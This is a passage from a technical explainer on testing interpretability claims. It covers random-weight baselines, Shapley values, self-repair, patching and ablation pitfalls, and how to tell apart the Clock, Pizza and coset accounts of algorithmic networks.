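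The paper cites similar results in which several kinds of interpretability method, including causal ones, gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It also reports its own experiments with BERT, a language model from 2018, in which the researchers trained probes to read from the model's activations whether a film review was positive. At every layer, the probes did much better than guessing. But the researchers also trained probes on 100 versions of BERT with random weights, and at no layer did the probes on the real model do significantly better than those. The words of a review already carry information about its sentiment, and some of that information remains after the review passes through random layers.

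BERT's middle layers still did significantly better than random ones on parts of speech. In another language model, Pythia-160m, probes predicted a place's location from its name, and the late layers did clearly better than randomized ones, although the embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variance.

The authors regard this kind of testing as a low bar. A correction for multiple tests would have fixed the salmon study, but they think interpretability has a deeper problem because several incompatible explanations may fit the same network equally well. A comparison with random networks can't distinguish between them. The authors therefore want researchers to state what they are trying to explain and how they measure success, report their uncertainty, and name all the explanations that fit instead of just one.

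The paper also answers several objections. Some researchers think that better methods will solve the problem without more statistics. The paper replies that many of the improved methods, such as probes with random baselines, are themselves statistical remedies. Others hold that a network really does run one particular algorithm. The paper doesn't deny this, but points out that the evidence must then distinguish that algorithm from the alternatives. Those who judge explanations by their usefulness still need a baseline to show that an explanation is useful. On computation, the paper notes that some controls need only one pass through the network and that 20 random versions are enough for a p-value below 0.05. It exempts exploratory work, which produces hypotheses rather than testing them.

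There was some debate outside the paper about an earlier finding that sparse autoencoders (networks that split activations into separate features) found seemingly meaningful features in random transformers. A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* accepts the result but attributes part of it to the automated system that labelled the features. This makes the finding less damaging to sparse autoencoders, but not to the combination of autoencoders and automated labelling, which researchers also use on trained networks.

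The choice of empty network matters. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which concerns language models' explanations of their own behaviour, uses two controls. The first repeats the fitting and intervention with shuffled labels, to test whether the procedure produces the effect by itself. The second uses a random direction with the typical statistics of the model's activations, to test whether any ordinary direction would work.

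For modular addition, an untrained network is an easy control to beat. It can't add, and keeping five frequencies won't change that, so the trained network would do far better. The comparison can still be informative. Fuentes and colleagues found that the median distortion across the key frequencies fell from 0.94 before training to 0.39 afterwards. But frequency 52 started at 0.404 and ended at 0.400, so training can't explain its low distortion.

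A network that has only memorised is a harder control, because it gets the training pairs right without a general method of addition. It also gives an extreme example of the weakness noted earlier, that a fitted cosine formula can get every sum right without matching the network. For example, a lookup table might give the right answer a high logit on each training pair and contain nothing about the other pairs. Even if a researcher fitted the cosines only to the training pairs, as Sager and colleagues did, every coefficient would be positive, because the high logits are all at the correct answer. The formula would classify every unseen pair correctly, but the lookup table would get nearly all of them wrong.

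### What a small p-value leaves open

A small p-value doesn't mean that the effect is large. In a random embedding, the five strongest frequencies rarely hold more than 11% of the energy. With enough simulations, an embedding in which they held 12% would give a very small p-value, but calling it a five-frequency code would be inaccurate because 88% of its energy would lie at other frequencies.

The p-value is also not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, because it is calculated by assuming that the null hypothesis is true. And a large p-value doesn't show that two things are equal, since a small or noisy experiment can miss real differences. To support a claim of near equality, Kousar and Zia set a margin of 0.10 percentage points, then checked that the whole 90% interval for the difference lay inside it. For the smallest MambaVision model, the interval ran from −0.044 to +0.016.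 The choice of margin is a judgement, and the margin is easier to meet in a model where ablating blocks does little damage anyway.

The result also applies only to the hypothesis that the researcher tested. *Null importance* (2026) distinguishes the null hypothesis that a method is meant to test from the one that its statistic can identify. A comparison with random frequencies can reject only the hypothesis that the chosen frequencies matter no more than others. The researcher may also want to reject the hypothesis that the network does not use Fourier multiplication, but this comparison cannot do so, because a network that used the same frequencies in a different algorithm would give an equally small p-value.

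## Why can removing a part misstate its importance?

Suppose a network has two parts, A and B, and scores 100% with both and 0% with neither. If either part is enough by itself, removing just one doesn't change the score, but removing both lowers it to 0%. If the network needs both parts, the score drops by 100 points when either one is removed, so the two parts' separate drops add up to 200% of the original score.

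Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its members, always add up to the right total. Start with every part removed, put the parts back one at a time in random order, and credit each part with the change in score when it returns. A part's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

φ(i) = the sum, over all sets S without part i, of [s!(n − s − 1)!/n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

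Here n is the number of parts, s is the number of parts in S, and v is the score when only the listed parts are present. In the first toy network, whichever part returns first gets all the credit, and in the second, whichever returns last does, so each part gets 50 points in both.

The two networks have the same values but different interactions between A and B. The interaction is v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither), which is −100 in the first network, where the parts are redundant, and +100 in the second, where they depend on each other.

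Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation because every subset of parts must be scored. Five frequencies have 32 subsets, but all 56 have about 7 × 10¹⁶, and the 144 heads of GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10⁴³. Researchers can sample random orders of the parts instead, although halving the sampling error takes four times as many orders. Most subsets also lack many parts at once, so the values depend heavily on how the network behaves when it is far from its normal state.

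### The five frequencies are redundant by one measure and not by another

In the idealised addition network with five equally strong cosines, the score is easy to calculate for all 32 subsets. The table uses the margin as the score. The last column shows how far the strongest wrong answer is from the correct one, in either direction, after the removal.

| Frequency | Margin if it alone is removed | Margin lost | Shapley value | Distance of strongest rival |
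|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.46 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 22 |
| 35 | 1.44 | 0.97 | 0.43 | 24 |
| 41 | 0.99 | 1.42 | 0.56 | 48 |
| 42 | 1.10 | 1.31 | 0.43 | 39 |
| 52 | 0.76 | 1.65 | 0.60 | 16 |
| Total | | 6.30 | 2.41 | |

This network resembles the first toy network when measured by accuracy. The cosine from any one frequency is enough to rank the correct answer first, so removing any four frequencies causes no errors. Removing the remaining one as well reduces accuracy to chance.

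When measured by margin, it resembles the second. Removing each frequency on its own lowers the margin by amounts that total 6.30, although the full margin is only 2.41. One frequency by itself gives almost no margin, so nearly all of the margin comes from combining frequencies. The ranking of frequencies also depends on the method. Removing frequency 42 lowers the margin by about a third more than removing 35 does, but their Shapley values are both 0.43. Frequency 42 is three times 14, so its near-misses fall close to those of 14, and it adds little to a small set that already contains 14.

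If a researcher removed the five frequencies one at a time and judged the damage by accuracy, none of them would appear to matter. Researchers should therefore report the effects of removing the frequencies individually and together, and state how they measured the damage.

Large networks can be redundant in the same way. When Kousar and Zia removed all the Mamba blocks or all the attention blocks from MambaVision image classifiers, the damage was 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the damage from removing the same blocks one at a time. Disturbances of the same size with shuffled content compounded much less, so most of the compounding depends on what the blocks compute. For pairs of neighbouring blocks, however, shuffled disturbances that kept the alignment between the two blocks reproduced most of the compounding.

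### Later layers can compensate for a missing part

In the toy networks, the remaining part does the same thing whether or not the other is present. In a deep network, later parts receive different inputs after an ablation and may change their outputs in a way that hides the damage, an effect researchers call self-repair.

Each part of a transformer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, and the final weights turn that total into logits. A part's direct effect on a logit is what its own output adds while everything else stays fixed. Its total effect also includes every change that removing it causes in later parts of the network.

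In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared the two in a 7-billion-parameter language model. They gave it 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport an athlete plays. For each prompt, they resample-ablated one layer at a time and recorded every later layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's original answer.

Ablating an attention layer often made a later attention layer contribute more. Late hidden layers, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, also lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. Compensation tracked direct effect most closely at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit between the two explained 92% of the variance.

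Earlier researchers had suspected dropout, but this model's training had not used it, so dropout can't be the only cause.

McGrath and colleagues use a small causal model to show why a harmless ablation is ambiguous. In this model, one part outputs x, which normally equals the input u. A later part adds f, so the final output is y = x + f.

- With erasure, f = −x. The later part always cancels the first, so y is 0 with or without it.
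- With self-repair, f = 0 normally and f = u if x is missing. The later part acts as a backup, so y is u with or without the first part.

Setting x to zero leaves the final output unchanged under both erasure and self-repair. But in the intact network, the first part contributes none of that output under erasure and all of it under self-repair.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the effect outside factual prompts and ablated single heads instead of whole layers. For Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, they used a million tokens (words or word pieces) of its training text. They define

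self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the logit even rose after the ablation. Heads in Pythia-1B's last layer also showed some repair, although no attention or hidden layer comes after them.

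Part of the explanation is normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a number S proportional to its size before the final weights read it. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so S falls to a smaller number S′ and every remaining contribution grows:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

For example, suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in scale hides more than half of the head's contribution, even though no other part has compensated for the head's removal.

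On the tokens where one head in a smaller Pythia model mattered most, S/S′ was above 1 in 91% of cases under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation contributes around 30%, which they describe both as a share of the direct effect and as a share of the self-repair. They treat the figure as only a rough indication.

Individual neurons also showed "anti-erasure". If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron normally responds by subtracting 0.7x, removing the head also removes the subtraction. The logit falls by 0.3x instead of x, which counts as self-repair of 0.7x. A few neurons often accounted for much of this self-repair, but they differed from prompt to prompt.

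More recent evidence suggests that such cancelling is common in undamaged models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, where −1 means opposite directions and 0 means unrelated ones. The pattern was absent before training and developed gradually.

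If a layer normally cancels part of the previous layer's output, removing the previous layer leaves less to cancel. Some apparent self-repair may therefore be a reduction in this normal cancellation rather than a response to damage. This can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-2 shows self-repair but lacks this cancellation between neighbouring layers.

Incomplete repair makes important parts look less important than they are, though they can usually still be detected. Rushing and Nanda expect it to matter most for borderline parts, which a researcher may wrongly include in a circuit or leave out. Repair can't affect the test that deletes frequencies from the addition network's logits, because the deletion happens at the output.

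### Patching and ablation can disagree without any repair

Patching copies a part's value from the network's run on one input into its run on another. Weight ablation edits the weights so that the part contributes nothing on any input. If patching a part changes the answer but ablating it does not, self-repair is an obvious possible explanation. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that the same disagreement can arise without self-repair.

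Suppose a network answers yes if its score is above 0 and no if it is below. The score is the sum of the outputs of two parts, neither of which affects the other. On input A each part outputs 1, so the score is 2 and the answer is yes. On input B each part outputs −0.5, so the score is −1 and the answer is no.

Patching either part from A into B replaces −0.5 with 1, so the score becomes 0.5 and the answer changes. Ablating either part replaces −0.5 with 0, so the score becomes −0.5 and the answer stays the same. Each part therefore looks dispensable under ablation even though it looks decisive under patching.

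The two methods measure different quantities. If a part's output is α and its weight in the score is β, then

- patching changes the score by β × (α on A − α on B)
- ablation changes the score by −β × (α on B)

Neither quantity limits the other. A part with a constant output shows the reverse pattern, since only ablating it has an effect.

Khemais also found that patching and removal disagreed in a small trained transformer that looks up values by key. Patching the output of its first hidden layer moved the network slightly past the donor input's result (a median of 104% of the way) and changed the answer in 85% of cases. After a weight edit removed the relevant directions from that layer, the network still answered 57% of the affected type of question correctly. This agrees with the theory but doesn't isolate the cause, because the later layers of a trained network can also respond to the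 edit.

The disagreement depends on whether the researcher replaces the part's contribution with its value on another input or with nothing. It does not depend on whether the researcher edits weights or activations. Khemais proves that removing the same directions from one part's activations or from its output weights has exactly the same effect on the rest of the network. In the trained networks, the effects of the two edits differed by less than 0.00001 logits.

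### Patching one direction can activate a dormant pathway

Researchers can also patch a single direction in a layer's activations, as they might to change one frequency in the addition network. If v is a direction of length 1, and p(A) and p(B) are the positions of the two activations along it, then

patched activation = activation on B + (p(A) − p(B)) × v

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that this can change the answer as predicted even if the network doesn't normally use v. For example, suppose activations have two coordinates. The horizontal coordinate differs between inputs, but no later part of the network reads it. The vertical coordinate would affect the output, but it is 0 on every input. Activation A is at (1, 0) and activation B is at (−1, 0).

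Patching horizontally moves B to (1, 0), which doesn't affect the output. Patching vertically changes nothing, since both activations have a vertical coordinate of 0. But patching along the diagonal moves B by (1, 1), to (0, 1). The horizontal difference between the inputs has produced a vertical value that never occurs naturally, which affects the later layers. Makelov and colleagues call the horizontal direction disconnected and the vertical one dormant.

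They also built a network with three hidden units that copies its input x. The units hold x, 0 and x, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the third unit does the copying. But if x is 1 and the researcher patches from an input of 5 along the diagonal of the first two units, the units become 3, 2 and 1, and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

Real hidden layers can contain many such directions. In GPT-2 small, each hidden layer has 3,072 neurons, but its output weights reduce their activity to 768 numbers, so activity along at least 2,304 dimensions has no effect on the rest of the model. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in one of these layers to control which name the model chooses in indirect object identification. Earlier work had found that this layer contributed little to the task.

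| What they patched | Fall in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| The trained direction in the hidden layer | 46.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% |
| The whole hidden layer | −8% |
| A trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% |

Patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the correct answer, so the layer doesn't normally carry the signal that patching one direction in it appears to reveal. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect, as a direction that really carries the signal should.

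In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard such cases as facts about how networks represent information. They have three main objections:

- The test also rejects a genuine direction. In the three-unit network, they remove the disconnected part from the direction of the third unit, and patching from 5 into 1 then gives 1.8 instead of 5.
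- The hidden-layer direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything. The logit difference can halve without any change in the answer.
- In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair.

The first objection depends on whether the direction is rescaled after its disconnected part is removed. Removing that part shortens the direction, and Wu and colleagues use the shortened version. But the patching formula requires a length of 1, and when the direction is rescaled to that length, the output is 5 and the third unit passes. By direct calculation, the diagonal direction then passes too, so the test can't distinguish the two in this network. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial here, because rotating the hidden units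 makes the diagonal direction the one that does the copying. They consider such a reinterpretation implausible for real models, where it would have to mix different components.

Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment and changed the answer in about 70% of cases with a residual-stream direction and in 4% with the hidden-layer one. The two groups agree on the measurements but still disagree about whether a dormant pathway counts as part of the network's mechanism. Makelov and colleagues' warning holds for claims about what the network normally does, because the whole-layer result supports it without the disputed test. Wu and colleagues are also right to demand many training examples and separate test examples. Khemais still cited the original finding as a caution in 2026, as did Kousar and Zia.

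### Does the part compute the answer or keep the network working?

Some parts do none of the computation being studied, but the network fails without them. A part may supply a constant that later layers depend on, or keep the residual stream at a normal size. Mean ablation preserves the constant, and Rushing and Nanda suggest holding the normalisation factor fixed during ablation.

Removing a part can also overstate its importance if the network is sensitive to any disturbance at that position. In the smallest MambaVision model, Kousar and Zia found that attention positions were several times more sensitive than Mamba positions to a disturbance of the same relative size. Across blocks, the damage from real ablations and the damage from shuffled ones had a rank correlation of 0.83, so ranking blocks by damage largely ranked them by how sensitive their positions were. Comparing each ablation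 with its shuffled control removes this effect.

Comparing log-probability with rank can help show whether an ablation removed information or only lowered the model's confidence. Shrinking all the logits by the same factor lowers the probability of the correct answer but doesn't change its rank. In MambaVision, real and shuffled ablations showed small differences in log-probability but almost none in rank, so Kousar and Zia attribute the differences to changes in confidence.

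The errors after an ablation also help show what the removed part did. Khemais's network sometimes had to translate a key before looking up its value. After the ablation, 99.3% of its answers to those questions were either correct or the value stored under the untranslated key. The network had lost the translation step in many cases but could still look up values. If the part had merely kept the network working, the errors would probably have been more varied.

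The Fourier account makes a similar prediction for each key frequency. In the idealised network, the strongest wrong answers are 16 away from the correct one after frequency 52 is removed, and 22 away after frequency 14 is removed. Frequencies in a real network differ in strength, so a researcher would have to recalculate these distances from that network's fitted coefficients. Errors or reduced margins at the predicted distances would be evidence that the removed frequency had been separating the correct answer from those wrong answers.

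## Can these tests separate two algorithms that use the same frequencies?

Two networks can place the numbers on the same kind of circle, get every sum right and still combine the numbers differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and some with constant attention, which always gives both numbers equal weight. They describe a network with ordinary attention that runs the Fourier multiplication algorithm, or Clock, and one with constant attention that runs the Pizza algorithm.

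### How Pizza adds

The Clock algorithm multiplies waves in a by waves in b to get the cosine and sine of the summed angle. The Pizza algorithm avoids those products by averaging the points for a and b on the circle.

A 12-hour clock can be drawn with 0 at the point (1, 0) and each hour 30° further round. To add 10 and 3, Pizza averages their points, (0.50, −0.87) and (0, 1), which gives (0.25, 0.07). This midpoint is in the direction 15°, half the angle of the right answer, 1, which is at 30°. In general, the midpoint is either at half the summed angle or opposite it. Doubling the midpoint's angle gives the right answer in both cases, because it turns the 180° difference between them into a full circle.

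The hidden neurons can double an angle approximately by using absolute values. For a midpoint at angle t,

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

and a rotated version of the formula gives sin 2t. Two neurons are enough for an absolute value, since one can output x when x is positive and the other −x when x is negative. In the example, the approximation gives 27° instead of 30°, and 1 is still the closest answer.

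The weakness of the method is that the midpoint moves towards the centre as the two numbers move apart on the circle. On the 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. Both midpoints are at the centre, although the sums are 8 and 10. The logits at one frequency are therefore

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

where the extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. With an odd modulus no two numbers are exactly opposite, but at modulus 59 the factor can still fall to 0.027. Several frequencies together solve most of the problem, because a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually closer on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the Pizza network's embedding, accuracy was 32.8%, and with three circles it was 91.4%. Three more circles, which work best on the pairs that the main ones handle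 badly, brought it to 100%.

### What the earlier tests would find in a Pizza network

A perfect Pizza network has logits |cos x| cos y, where x = w(a − b)/2 and y = w(a + b − c). A researcher who fits the Clock formula to this network is fitting a multiple of cos y. Over all pairs (a, b) and answers c, x and y vary independently, apart from small rounding effects.

1. The best multiple is the average of |cos x|, which is 2/π, or about 0.64.
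2. The fitted wave has variance (2/π)² × ½ = 2/π².
3. The Pizza logits have variance ½ × ½ = ¼.
4. The fraction of variance explained is 2/π² divided by ¼, which is 8/π², or about 0.81.

This agrees with the 0.81 that Sager and colleagues measured on artificial Pizza logits. They got the same figure when they fitted the Pizza formula to Clock logits, as expected, because the score is a squared correlation and therefore symmetric. The number of frequencies doesn't affect the score, because waves in c at different frequencies are uncorrelated.

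A Clock fit well above 81%, such as the 95% in Nanda and colleagues' main network, rules out pure Pizza but not a mixture of the two. A network that ran Clock on half its circles and Pizza on the other half, with equal weights, would score 94%. Zhong and colleagues think such hybrids may exist, because their networks changed gradually from one type to the other as they varied the strength of attention.

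The ablations of the logits do no better. The extra factor in the Pizza formula is itself a sum of waves:

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| = 2/π + (4/(3π)) cos(w(a − b)) − smaller terms

Multiplying the constant 2/π by cos(w(a + b − c)) gives Clock logits at 64% of their normal height. The next term gives waves in 2wa and 2wb, which have double the frequency. A researcher who keeps only the products of waves at the key frequencies would delete these, unless the doubled frequencies are also key frequencies. Deleting them turns the Pizza network's logits into exactly a set of Clock logits.

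Pizza would therefore pass the sufficiency test. The loss might even fall, because every pair would now get the same factor of 0.64, including the nearly opposite pairs that previously had a factor near zero. Nanda and colleagues attributed the lower loss in their test to the removal of noise, but loss can also fall when the deleted components helped compute the answer.

Pizza would also pass the necessity test. Deleting the key frequencies leaves a factor of |cos(w(a − b)/2)| − 2/π at each frequency. This factor is negative for 44% of pairs (a, b), and for those pairs it counts against the correct answer. The loss would therefore be high, as it is for a real Clock network after the same deletion.

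### Statistics that tell them apart

Zhong and colleagues used two statistics. One depends on how the logits respond to small changes in the input. The gradient of a logit with respect to an embedding is the direction in which a small change would raise that logit fastest. Gradient symmetricity is

the average, over sampled a, b and c, of the cosine similarity between the gradients of logit c with respect to the embeddings of a and b

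Pizza uses only the sum of the two embeddings, so a small change to either has the same effect, and the ideal similarity between the gradients for the two embeddings is 1. For an ideal Clock with one frequency, the two gradients point at angles w(c − b) and w(c − a), so their similarity is cos(w(a − b)), which averages to 0 over all pairs of a and b.

The other statistic looks for the extra factor in the Pizza formula. For the correct answer, cos(w(a + b − c)) is 1, so the correct logit in a Pizza network depends only on the difference a − b. Distance irrelevance is

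(average, over differences d, of the standard deviation of the correct logit among pairs with a − b = d) / (its standard deviation over all pairs)

It is 0 if the difference determines the correct logit, and near 1 if the difference has nothing to do with it.

| Measurement | Ordinary attention (Clock) | Constant attention (Pizza) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.85 | 0.17 |
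| Accuracy with three circles kept | 100% | 91.4% |
| Accuracy with one circle kept | Unrelated to a − b | Zero at certain values of a − b |

The last row comes from an ordinary ablation, which can separate the two algorithms if the researcher records which sums the network gets wrong and not only how many. Fit can also help if the researcher compares both formulas on the same network. On single circles of the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the logits and the Clock formula explained 75%.

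Sager and colleagues applied distance irrelevance to the modulo-31 networks whose strongest frequencies they had compared with random ones, and got values between 0.976 and 0.990. One minus the square of the statistic is roughly the share of the correct logit's variance that is associated with the difference between the inputs, which here is 2% to 5%. Chance alone would give about 3%, because each difference has only 31 pairs. The same calculation gives 97% for the Pizza network in the table and 28% for the Clock network, so the Clock network is not a perfectly clean example of its type.

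They also added the Pizza formula to the Clock formula and measured how much the fit improved. It improved by 0.19 in an artificial Pizza network but by at most 0.0012 in their trained networks, about the same as for random noise. This is good evidence against Pizza but weaker evidence for Clock, which explained only 57% of the logit variance under ordinary training and 42% under equalized training. The unexplained part had little in common between networks with different starting weights, so it is probably not a second algorithm they all share.

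Unlike distance irrelevance, gradient symmetricity is fixed by the architecture in the two-layer networks of He and colleagues. The input to the hidden layer is the sum of the two embeddings, so the gradients with respect to them are identical and the score is 1 whatever the weights are. The score therefore gives no information about what training produced. Zhong and colleagues use a low score to identify Clock-like networks and rely on distance irrelevance to identify Pizza.

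The two algorithms also don't cover every network. Of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained to full accuracy, only 34% had embeddings that met their strict standard for circles. With two, three or four layers, the share was 6% to 12%. The others learned lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left those networks' algorithms for later work.

### One algorithm or two?

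McCracken and colleagues (2025) and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2026) dispute the division and argue that the supposedly different networks run a single algorithm. Some algebra shows how both views can be reasonable. Suppose a hidden neuron adds a wave in a to a wave in b, with shifts φ and ψ. Its input is

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ) = 2 cos(w(a − b)/2 + (φ − ψ)/2) × cos(w(a + b)/2 + (φ + ψ)/2)

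The neuron outputs this value if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose also that its output weights form a wave in c with shift φ + ψ, and that many such neurons have evenly spread shifts.

If φ and ψ are equal in every neuron, the neurons' contributions add up to the Pizza formula. If the difference between φ and ψ also varies evenly from neuron to neuron, the extra factor averages to a constant and the total is the Clock formula. The same kind of neuron can therefore produce either set of logits, and no part of the network has to multiply two waves directly.

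The networks of He and colleagues fit the equal-shift case. They add the embeddings first, so φ and ψ must be equal. The researchers also found that the output shift is twice the input shift and that the shifts are spread almost evenly. The logits of these networks should therefore follow the Pizza formula. Sager and colleagues' networks have separate weights for the two numbers, so the shifts can differ. This algebra leaves out their second hidden layer, but it does show that a high distance irrelevance doesn't have to come from the multiplication that attention makes possible.

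Whether this counts as one algorithm or two depends on the level of description. Zhong and colleagues define Pizza by its pattern of outputs, partly because the trained circuits were more complicated than the simple formula with absolute values. Their statistics separate two kinds of output, and constant attention made networks worse on nearly opposite pairs when only one circle was left. But these results don't show that the neurons behind the two kinds of output work on different principles.

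### When a result counts for one account over another

A test discriminates between two accounts only if they predict different results. In terms of probability,

odds of A against B after the test = odds before × (probability of the result if A is true / probability of the result if B is true)

If the result is equally likely under both accounts, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. So deleting the key frequencies may raise the loss ten-million-fold without changing the odds between Clock and Pizza. The same result can be strong evidence against a third account, such as memorisation, which predicts little damage.

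Even researchers who set out to test a rival account can find this rule hard to apply, as a dispute about networks that combine permutations shows.

### Groups, permutations and cosets

A group is a set with a rule for combining any two members to give a member of the set. The rule must be associative, one member must leave any member it is combined with unchanged, and every member must have an inverse that undoes it. The whole numbers 0 to 112 form a group under addition modulo 113. The ways of shuffling a row of items also form a group, called a permutation group.

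Three cups in positions 1, 2 and 3 can be shuffled in six ways. If one shuffle moves the cup in position 2 to position 3, and the next moves the cup in position 3 to position 1, then together they move the cup in position 2 to position 1. Unlike with addition, doing two different shuffles in the opposite order usually gives a different result.

A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group, such as the two shuffles that leave the cup in position 2 where it is. Combining every member of the subgroup with the same further shuffle gives a coset. This subgroup has three cosets of two shuffles each: those that move that cup to position 1, those that leave it in position 2, and those that move it to position 3. Addition modulo 113 has no useful cosets, because the size of a subgroup must divide the size of the group and 113 is prime.

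A representation assigns a matrix to each member of a group, so that multiplying the matrices for two members gives the matrix for their combination. For addition, rotation by the angle wx represents the number x. Its entries are cosines and sines, and multiplying the rotations for a and b gives the rotation by w(a + b). For three cups, each matrix can be a 3 × 3 grid with a 1 marking each cup's old and new positions and 0s elsewhere. A representation may split into smaller ones, and those that can't split further are called irreducible. These take the place of frequencies, because any table of values on the group is a sum of parts that belong to different irreducible representations.

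### Two accounts of the same networks

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks with one hidden layer to combine the 120 permutations of five items. They proposed that the network turns the inputs into matrices R(a) and R(b), multiplies them, and scores each answer c by

trace of R(a) × R(b) × R(c)⁻¹

The trace, which is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, is largest when the product is the identity matrix, and this happens when c is the right answer. With rotation matrices, the trace is 2 cos(w(a + b − c)), so the Clock algorithm is a special case.

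The main network used two of the seven irreducible representations. One, called "standard", consists of 4 × 4 matrices. The other is the sign, a single number that is 1 for half the permutations and −1 for the rest. Together they accounted for almost all of the embeddings and 84.8% of the variance in the logits. The ablation results were also consistent with the proposal. Removing the part of the hidden layer that corresponds to the standard matrix of the combined permutation raised the loss from 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55. Removing the sign part raised it to 0.0009, and removing the parts that depend on only one input did not raise it.

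Chughtai and colleagues found the same general pattern in seven groups, but the evidence that the proposed terms are sufficient was mixed. For addition modulo 113 and modulo 118, keeping only those terms raised the average loss, both in networks with one hidden layer and in transformers. In the transformers that add modulo 113, the loss rose from 2.67 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.02, whereas Nanda and colleagues had seen it fall. The transformers' loss also rose for two of the other five groups.

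In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2024), Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated the set-up with 128 networks and concluded instead that most neurons sort permutations into cosets. They also saw activity concentrated in a few representations, but found no evidence of matrix multiplication except in the sign representation, where it is only multiplication by 1 or −1.

In terms of the cups, such a neuron might check whether the combined shuffle sends the cup in position 2 to position 1. It gets one number that depends on where the first shuffle sends that cup, and another that depends on which position the second shuffle sends to position 1. Training sets these numbers so that they cancel if the two positions match. The neuron is therefore silent whenever the combined shuffle sends the cup from 2 to 1, so when it fires, the output weights lower the logits of all permutations that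 send 2 to 1. With five cups there are 25 such checks, one for each pair of starting and finishing positions, and together they identify the right permutation.

### Why cosets look like representations

Suppose a neuron's input depends only on where the shuffle of three cups sends cup 2, with values v₁, v₂ and v₃ for the three cosets. To find the part that belongs to the sign representation, one multiplies each value by the shuffle's sign and adds up the results. Every coset contains one shuffle with sign 1 and one with sign −1, so the total is

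v₁ − v₁ + v₂ − v₂ + v₃ − v₃ = 0

The sign part is zero whatever the three values are. Apart from the average, the neuron's input belongs entirely to the one remaining representation.

Stander and colleagues prove in general that summing a representation's matrices over a subgroup gives zero unless every member of the subgroup leaves some direction unchanged. Most representations have no such direction for a large subgroup, so a function that is constant on the subgroup's cosets can contain only the few that do. For five items, apart from the average, sorting by where one item goes gives only the standard representation, and sorting by sign gives only the sign representation. Chughtai and colleagues found the standard and sign representations.

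The two accounts are even closer than this suggests. The 25 yes-or-no facts about which position goes where form a 5 × 5 grid whose rows and columns each add to 1, so only 16 of them are free to vary. The standard matrix also has 4 × 4 = 16 entries, and fixed weights can convert either set into the other. Chughtai and colleagues recovered the standard matrix from the hidden layer with an error below 10⁻⁸, but the same should be possible in a network that computes coset membership.

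Even the formulas for the logits agree. The trace of the standard matrix is the number of items that a permutation leaves in place, minus 1. In the formula above, this equals the number of positions that the right answer and c send to the same place, minus 1. The number of such positions is also the number of cosets they share. The correlation between the formulas was 0.90 for Clock and Pizza, but here it is exactly 1, so no fit to the logits could separate the accounts.

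Ablating the standard part of the hidden layer couldn't separate the two algorithms either, because it would delete the matrix and the coset information together. Stander and colleagues didn't repeat all of the earlier ablations exactly. In their own ablations, they removed every neuron that failed their test for cosets. Accuracy didn't change in 126 of the 128 networks, and it was 98% and 99% in the other two. This shows that the coset neurons are sufficient for nearly all of the accuracy, but those neurons could also carry the representation.

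### The interventions meant to decide

Stander and colleagues then changed the networks in ways that should damage a coset circuit only under certain conditions, and averaged the results over the 128 networks.

| Change | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Swap the two embeddings | 1% | 4.76 |
| Flip the sign of both inputs to each neuron | 100% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Flip the sign of the left input only | 0% | 22.39 |
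| Replace the activation function with the absolute value | 100% | 3.69 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Add noise with mean 1 to the neurons' inputs | 88% | 0.029 |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 0.0021 |

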